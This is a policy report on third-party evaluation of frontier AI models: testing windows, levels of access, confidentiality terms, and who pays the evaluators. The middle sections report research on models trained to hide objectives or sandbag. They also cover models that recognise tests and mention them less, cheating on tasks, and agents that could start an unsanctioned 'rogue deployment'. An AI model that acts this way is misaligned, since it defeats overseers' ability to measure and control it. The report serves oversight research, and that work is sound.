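The novice trial in biology kept its participants in the laboratory for eight weeks, twice the EU's 20 business days and eight times as long as a one-week window. Without AI, 6.6% of participants completed the core tasks. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, to 13.2%, would probably need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had.

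Smaller studies may be possible. AISI put human uplift studies in its most thorough tier of testing, which it said could take several weeks. A computer-based study might fit into a month if researchers had already designed the tasks and recruited the participants. But AISI thought human studies were too slow to cover every danger. It planned to use them to learn what level of ability should cause concern, and then to watch for that level with cheaper automated tests, which means the human studies can happen between releases.

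### Work that can happen before the window

Building the tests takes the most time and doesn't require the new model. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range, then needed only four days in November 2026 to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it.

Prepared tests also allowed AISI to learn something useful about Opus 4.6 in three working days. AISI found no sabotage of safety research in its scenarios. The model mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. These results suggest that Opus 4.6 was better than the earlier models at recognising tests but mentioned them less often.

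AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently outside a test. Preparing tests in advance helps most with dangers people have already thought of. Apollo had prepared tests for Opus 4.6 too, but they were uninformative because the model appeared to detect that it was being tested, and there was no time to develop new ones.

Developers can also give outsiders an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's outside red-teamers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch, though OpenAI did not state how long each person had. An evaluator could do the slow work on an early checkpoint, then use the final days or weeks to check whether the results still hold.

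Testing an early version is only useful if the model doesn't change too much before release. Anthropic found no significant differences between the versions of Sonnet 4.5 it shared with outside evaluators and the released model, on the behaviours that it or the evaluators had studied. AISI likewise confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the final version. Both checks are reassuring, but they cover only two models and the behaviours somebody chose to test. Quick rechecks can also miss real changes. If training after the main test raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60%, a recheck with 100 tasks probably won't detect it.

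Safeguards are even harder to test early, because a developer can change a filter days before launch. This happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem with the model's cyber safeguards and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. A developer could reduce this problem by freezing the safeguards a few days before release so that outsiders can retest them.

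### Work that can continue after release

Some behaviour is too rare to catch reliably in any realistic period of testing before release. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw into code once in a million requests. One group of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 used only about 52,000 prompts. Monitoring real use is a better way to find such behaviour.

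Charnock and colleagues say that, under the EU Code, outside evaluators who monitor a released model should get the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning. This would let them finish elicitation work they had to cut short. Late results are useful if the developer can still tighten its filters, retrain the model or withdraw it, but much less useful if the model's weights are already public.

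Evaluators can also assess a company at regular intervals instead of waiting for a new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol later that year, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to important questions from the pilot, so it did not have to start again.

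METR thinks evaluators can't answer some questions with a pre-deployment test. For example, if future models misbehave less, METR will want to know whether they have improved or merely learned to avoid the company's monitoring. To find out, it would need deep access to the company's internal systems rather than more days with the finished model.

### Should developers have to give more time?

Developers object to longer windows mainly because they delay release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so four weeks of outside testing would have taken up more than a third of that time. A company that waits for its evaluators could lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers' staff also have to supervise the testing and answer questions, often while they are busy with the launch.

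Industry resisted these demands while the EU was drafting its Code. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond existing norms. The table shows that it did, but the usual length of a testing window is not evidence that it is long enough.

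The delay would be shorter if outside testing overlapped with the last weeks of training and with the company's own internal use of the model. But evaluators would then spend more of their time on a version the public never gets. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days. Extra staff could help when there is less time, and so could access to a model's internal signals, which can give more precise results from fewer attempts. Neither helps much with a long test that evaluators have to debug and run again.

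Not every release needs four weeks. The Code exempts signatories from outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full risk assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The exemption is sensible for small updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and a benchmark with 100 tasks could easily miss a ten-point rise. The Code therefore calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error.

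## How much does deeper access change what an evaluator finds?

Even an evaluator with plenty of time can miss a problem if the evidence is in the model's internals, its training data or reasoning that the developer keeps private. In experiments so far, evaluators who could train a model further were much better at finding its hidden abilities. Tools for examining a model's internals have had mixed results.

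### What querying a model can and cannot show

In early 2024, the few outside audits of leading models were voluntary and mostly black-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should also have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

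Black-box testing can prove that a problem exists, since one harmful answer is enough. It can also estimate how often a problem occurs in a particular kind of use. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 clean answers is 0.997<sup>1000</sup>, or about 5%. But this estimate applies only to requests like those in the sample. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for weak spots, or a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

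Queries alone can't prove that a model will never fail, because nobody can try every input. They also reveal little about the causes of a model's behavior. When a system refuses a request, an auditor with only query access may not know whether the model declined it or a separate filter blocked it. Asking the model is unreliable, because models often misdescribe how they reached their decisions.

White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for failures. They can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use them to find inputs that produce a harmful answer, rather than relying on trial and error. This works very well against image systems but is harder with text, because words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can. Even so, Casper and colleagues noted that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people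 who had used gradients on an open model and then tried the same prompts on the closed one. A black-box auditor can therefore sometimes use attacks found with white-box methods.

Examining a model's internals might also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for pandering in the model's answers. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But an auditor who finds no trace may have used a poor detection method, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

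Full access doesn't remove uncertainty for developers either. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its GPT-6 Astra system card explaining that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box audits should be the minimum because they work on any system, carry less risk than deeper access, and measure how the system behaves. The last advantage has weakened since 2024 because newer models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. This paper and Casper's disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that some audits need more than queries. Three of Casper's co-authors were at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access.

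### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers can test whether access helps by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it when questioned. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it.

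That result was encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to determine how much each kind of access contributes. With three successes in four attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The exercise also included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would wrongly report a hidden problem in one.

In *AuditBench*, a much larger follow-up, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which worked better.

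The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations.

The most useful tools were black-box. One used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%, and two similar tools raised it to 53.2% and 51.6%. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with conversation alone. On the hardest group, the best improvement from any tool was only 2.1 percentage points.

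One case shows how white-box tools can help without being necessary. A group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using conversation alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 attempts. A white-box tool that translates activations into recognisable concepts revealed themes of regulation and criticism of government. This led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight attempts. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

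These results are evidence that deeper access doesn't always lead to better audits, but they are weaker evidence that white-box access isn't worth having. The agent often missed the significance of what a tool had found, or followed a false lead, and a human specialist or a stronger agent might have done better. The hidden behaviours were also artificial, and behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be harder to find. Because the agent could make ten guesses, the study didn't measure how often an audit would raise a false alarm.

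Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and like any developer, Anthropic could avoid some trouble if outsiders didn't need access to its models' internals. But the researchers released the models and the auditing agent, so others can check the results or try better tools.

### Finding abilities that a model hides

A model may also hide what it can do by performing below its real ability on a test. This is called sandbagging, and it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI tested ways to detect it.

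One team trained two of five models to underperform deliberately on certain tests, known as sandbagging, and another team had to identify which ones. The auditors had prompts, test records and a tool for detecting signs of deception in the models' activations, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The activation tool correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors had trouble knowing when to trust it.

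In the next phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models (train them further). Training on a single worked example from a test brought every sandbagging model up to its full ability on that test. The auditors found the model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, because the extra training sometimes improved the harmless models too.

Such improvements are a problem for an auditor who wants to catch a model hiding its ability. They are less of a problem for an evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do, because the higher score is the better estimate either way. Fine-tuning is therefore more useful for estimating the upper limit of a model's ability than for working out why it scored badly.

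The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second. Four people working full-time could finish both phases in a week and a half, so fine-tuning can fit into a normal pre-deployment window if the evaluators have prepared. In an earlier practice game, where the opposing team made little effort to hide anything, prompting and reading the test records mostly worked. Deeper access seems to matter more when a model is good at concealment.

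The study was small, with one team of auditors and ten models across both games. The models underperformed because people had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model sandbagging to pursue its own goals might resist fine-tuning better. But it might also reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

### What written reasoning can add before release

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide the full version from the public but have shown it to some evaluators. METR had this access when it tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and it changed how METR could interpret the scores. A low score might mean that a model can't do a task or that it chose not to. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also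 used the review to find many cases of cheating, where a high score would have been misleading.

METR described a similar check in more detail that November, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It examined 81 records with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. An automated monitor flagged seven runs, but people who read them found that all seven were false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in earlier work, so it would probably miss some real ones. METR called its evidence weak and drew no confident conclusion from such a small sample.

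A model's reasoning is informative only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent. METR therefore sent OpenAI a list of questions, and OpenAI replied that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR could not verify this independently. The value of access to the reasoning depended partly on information that only OpenAI had.

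The written reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An evaluator with only the written reasoning can't tell whether the newer model was worse at recognising tests or recognised them without writing it down.

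Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason. It points to steering, which alters a model's activations to change its behaviour and was part of the alignment testing of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own white-box work supports the argument, since it found signs inside a model that it recognised tests. OpenAI also concluded from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that auditors needed methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Neither developer's experience shows that an outside team could get the same results in a week or two, and *AuditBench* gives reason to doubt that it would be easy.

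Some questions depend more on how a company uses and monitors its model than on the model itself. In METR's pilot with four developers in early 2026, each company shared the raw reasoning of its best internal model, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR could not have reached that conclusion from white-box access to the models alone, because the conclusion depended on what the companies' monitoring would catch.

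### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies often describe access in vague terms, which makes it hard to know what a test could have found. Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary that separates access to the model, information about it, and time. They group these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the previous level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Matching term in the EU Code, according to Charnock and colleagues |
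|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, and the ability to turn filters on or off | System prompt, main topics included in and excluded from training data, statements about internal test results, and how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, token probabilities, and the filters' responses | Detailed test methods and settings for tools and the running model | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
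| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full control over the training objective, and direct access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, and data used for safety training | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

AL2 can save time, for example by giving evaluators token probabilities. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting its answer with a particular dangerous instruction. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer. With token probabilities, the evaluator may be able to read off the 1% after asking once. The benefit is smaller for long agent tasks, where success depends on thousands of choices.

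The access levels don't exactly match the usual black-box and white-box categories. Charnock and colleagues count written reasoning and helpful-only models as black-box, because evaluators can use both without seeing the model's internals. They class fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, although Casper and colleagues listed fine-tuning with white-box techniques. These differences affect what an evaluator should ask for. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning needed only the model access in AL1, and the fine-tuning that exposed sandbagging needed only AL2. The public evidence for AL3 is weaker.

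Charnock and colleagues matched their access levels to the EU Code of Practice based on their own interpretation. The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify in detail what that involves. Under the Code, appropriate measures may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, and Charnock and colleagues assigned one access level to each. They accept that others could read the Code differently, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

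Parts of the match between the access levels and the Code's terms are hard to defend. AL1 is matched to "best practice", which the Code uses for methods that are accepted among developers, but AL1 includes at least 20 business days of testing, which evaluators rarely get. AL2 is matched to "the state of the art" because companies have provided its main elements before. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. But the examples come from different companies and arrangements, so they don't show that any one evaluator has had everything in AL2. AL3 includes white-box testing, but Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed model.

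Still, the levels are useful without the legal interpretation. If a report stated that its evaluators had AL1 access except for a helpful-only version of the model, readers would know that refusals might have hidden some of the model's abilities.

### What deeper access could cost

Developers worry about three costs of giving outsiders more access: leaks of design secrets, misuse of models without safeguards, and demands on their staff.

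Leaks are a risk even if an evaluator never receives a copy of the model. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients could reveal more. An evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. But Casper and colleagues point out that developers regularly hire each other's researchers, who may carry more of this knowledge than an evaluator does.

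The danger of misuse doesn't always rise with the access level. A criminal could immediately use a helpful-only model, which is part of AL1. The activations and gradients included in AL3 would be more useful to a competitor with the expertise to analyse them. A company that limits outsiders to black-box access may therefore protect its trade secrets while giving them the version most dangerous to the public. In UK AISI's accident in July 2026, agents without misuse filters acted against real people online, although no one had stolen a model.

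Developers can reduce these risks with confidentiality agreements, secure rooms on their premises, and research interfaces that keep the model on their own servers. Inspectors in other fields already work under such rules, including the more than 300 experts who inspect nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that AI has no equivalent international standard for secure outside assessments. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can probably keep the risks of AL2 low, but they base this mainly on practice in other industries, because few outsiders have had this much access to closed models.

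Staff time is harder to save with technology. People at the company have to set up the access, supervise the tests and check what information leaves the company. METR's pilot took substantial effort from staff at all four companies, partly because nobody had a template for it. Later rounds should take less effort. By the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had a guide to its Codex tools for outside assessors, which it can reuse. Sharing existing code can also save evaluators a lot of work, since Casper and colleagues estimate that preparing to fine-tune a model properly often takes weeks or months.

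### Would better safeguards have stopped the Mythos leak?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. A small group from a Discord forum was using it without permission the same day, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The group got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, after guessing the model's web address from the format Anthropic had used for other models.

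Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware traces the leak to an earlier breach at Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI developers, and says that breach followed one at the software supplier LiteLLM. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the group's activity had affected its own systems. A member told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage.

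The leak supports developers' concern that every outside organisation with access creates another way in, but it is poor evidence against giving evaluators deeper access. The reports describe people using the model and do not suggest that they saw its internals or copied its weights. Limiting outsiders to black-box access would not have prevented the leak, because the group obtained that kind of access. The reports also do not identify the supplier as a safety evaluator.

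Keeping the weights on Anthropic's servers would not have helped either, since the group didn't need them. Stricter login controls might have helped. If the system had required credentials tied to an approved person and device, guessing the address would not have been enough. If the group used the contractor's own login, Anthropic would also have needed to limit that account to the models the contractor's work required, and to close it when the work ended. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly concludes that Anthropic had relied on a supplier's environment where it needed technical controls.

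Activity logs could have alerted Anthropic to unfamiliar users, but only after they had got in. A confidentiality agreement might have deterred the contractor, but not the other members of the group, who had signed nothing. On-site testing would have protected best against someone guessing an address from home. Working on-site would have been impractical for the organisations using Mythos to secure their own software, but a team of four evaluators could work in a locked room for a week.

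## Who may publish the results, and who pays the evaluator?

Outside evaluators who see unreleased models or internal records usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, which gives the developer some control over what they publish. The developer may also pay them, and it decides whether to invite them back. Either the agreement or the evaluators' interest in pay and future work can make a report more favorable to the developer than the evidence warrants, even if it contains nothing false.

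### What a company can remove from a report

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. In a note on its independence, METR explained that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. According to Sato, none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

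METR attached the same note to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and to its report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In the June report, METR added that it and OpenAI informally understood that the review would check only for confidential information. METR had changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This right matters even if OpenAI does not use it, because readers would never see a conclusion that the company had blocked.

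The terms were better in METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the pilot without public notice, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left after a bad result.

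METR was unusually open about how its wish to stay on good terms with the companies had affected the report. It pushed back on few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An editor might have cut those claims anyway, but METR also had a relationship with the companies to protect.

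In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies and give them access like an employee's. Anthropic began with METR, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators have moved into Anthropic and that the company has no veto over their conclusions.

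METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible because the assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one without seeing that evidence.

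METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of that report therefore know more precisely than readers of the pilot report how much they must take on trust.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

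The terms are stricter about conversations. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a safeguard had been off for a month, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm a claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. This protects OpenAI from hearsay but weakens interviews as a source, and they may be the only way to learn about problems that nobody wrote down.

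Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. This gives them less access than employees have.

Evaluators can make a company's influence on their reviews easier to see by publishing drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it released both its original review and a version that took account of Anthropic's planned changes. It recommended the original and explained the differences in an appendix. Publishing both versions takes little extra work and shows readers which criticisms the company answered by revising its report.

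Confidentiality also limits who can check an evaluator's work internally. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a mistake.

An NDA isn't the only thing that can keep results private, as the American government centre found when officials told it to stop publishing.

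### Testing a model without the developer's permission

A researcher with an ordinary account can test a public model and publish the results without showing them to the developer. But the researcher has to accept the developer's terms of use, which commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Studying how well those safeguards work may require such attempts, and the developer can then suspend the account, possibly halfway through the study.

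Researchers in the United States also worry about two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from section 1201 for research on AI trustworthiness. It thought the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms.

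Some contracts restrict even routine testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence forbidding any "test or review" of its product. The school nearly signed, even though it had AI governance experts on its staff. It got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, and Ho and colleagues suggest the clause may have been standard wording nobody had thought about. A US federal agency would have had less freedom to accept such a clause, because procurement rules require agencies to preserve their ability to test what they buy.

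A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test its models in good faith and within stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts. The technical safe harbour would either let a trusted outside body, such as a university, approve researchers or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. This protection matters because a company can end a project by closing an account, without going to court.

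Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported such protections. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections for software security testing don't clearly cover research on bias or harmful outputs. He added that real examples of research people had abandoned out of fear would help make the case, which suggests that the size of the problem was hard to document.

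*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, added a proposal for reporting the flaws researchers find. It called for a standard report form, rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw affects. The last part addresses a problem that Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had described at the workshop. A flaw in one developer's model may also affect every company that builds on it, and researchers have no settled procedure for deciding whom to tell.

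Developers have adopted parts of this. By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all offered some legal protection to people who reported security flaws, though Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith. These promises mainly covered security flaws, such as a bug that exposes other users' data. It is unclear whether, by late 2026, any of the four had extended them to safety research in general and protected researchers' accounts. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still listed safe harbours among the measures that developers and policymakers should introduce.

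Developers reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established good practice. A professional evaluator can meet that condition more easily than a graduate student can, so the rules would have to describe acceptable conduct, not just acceptable employers.

### How payment can bias an evaluator

If a company chooses and pays its evaluator, an evaluator who reports bad news may lose the next contract to one who doesn't. This can bias the results even without a bribe, because evidence about AI models is often unclear and the evaluator can interpret it in the company's favor.

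*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares evaluators paid by developers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings.

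METR avoids this problem by funding its work with donations. It states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models). Donations can also support a large evaluator. METR reported on its *Updates* page in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. For comparison, UK AISI's budget for 2025/26 was about $88 million, though METR's donors may be paying over several years.

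But METR still needs the companies' cooperation. It lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone could download. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out both financial and operational dependence on the company, and it is doubtful whether any invited evaluator of closed models fully meets them.

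An evaluator's personal ties to developers can matter too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's access at any time.

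The criticism of METR's authority is right, but METR's record doesn't suggest that it protects the companies. Its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and publicly reported several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported a similar result for OpenAI. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove.

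Goodfire has a more obvious conflict. It studies models' internals and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm has a reason to please a client that might one day buy it, whatever the client pays for the assessment. Goodfire may still be very useful to OpenAI, but readers should probably treat its work as consulting.

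### The auditing experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from environmental auditing in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

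The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. Under this system, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting factories choose them. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

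Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as they would be if the auditors were choosing numbers that passed.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Many of them also worked under the old system for other factories, so hiring more honest people doesn't fully explain the difference. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

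The experiment shows that the system changed auditors' behaviour. Because the system introduced several changes at once, the experiment can't establish how much of the improvement random assignment or central payment would have produced without the repeat measurements.

### Would the same system work for AI?

In any industry, assigning evaluators and paying them from a pool should weaken their incentive to please a client. Random assignment is harder to make work when only a few teams can do the evaluation. If three teams can test a model's ability to help with biological weapons and one has a conflict of interest, the company can easily guess that its evaluator will be one of the other two and stay on good terms with both.

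Random checks also work less well when each evaluator produces few reports. Suppose a checker repeats one in five results. An environmental auditor who falsifies 20 readings has a 99% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>). An AI evaluator who publishes three misleading reports has only a 49% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>). A regulator could check every important report instead, but this would need even more of the scarce experts.

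The biggest difference is that a chimney has a true emission level, which a second engineer can measure, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about what counts as the right answer. For instance, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times as high when METR counted cheating as success. Two honest teams could treat cheating differently, and paying them to agree would encourage them to copy the most common method.

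A checker can verify parts of an AI evaluation by rerunning the same tasks on the same model, regrading the saved records, and seeing whether the evaluator followed a plan written before the test. Rerunning the tasks requires the developer to keep the exact version of the model available. Judgements about what the scores mean need a different kind of check, such as a review by a second expert team that explains where and why it disagrees.

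### Three proposals for choosing and paying evaluators

Brundage and colleagues, Kalkar and colleagues, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) have recently proposed different ways to handle these problems.

| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who oversees the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Presumably the company, under standard terms that prevent it from shopping for a favourable auditor | Not settled; urgent study of alternatives to payment by the company | A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government |
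| Licensed verification organisations (Kalkar and colleagues) | The administrator of a shared fund | Companies, through compulsory fees to the fund | A designation and oversight body, inside or outside government |
| Federally funded research centres (Federation of American Scientists) | The US Defense Department | The US government | The sponsoring agency, with cleared federal agencies making the final decision on each model |

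Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, internal use of AI and decision-making. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more confidential information and make fewer assumptions. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

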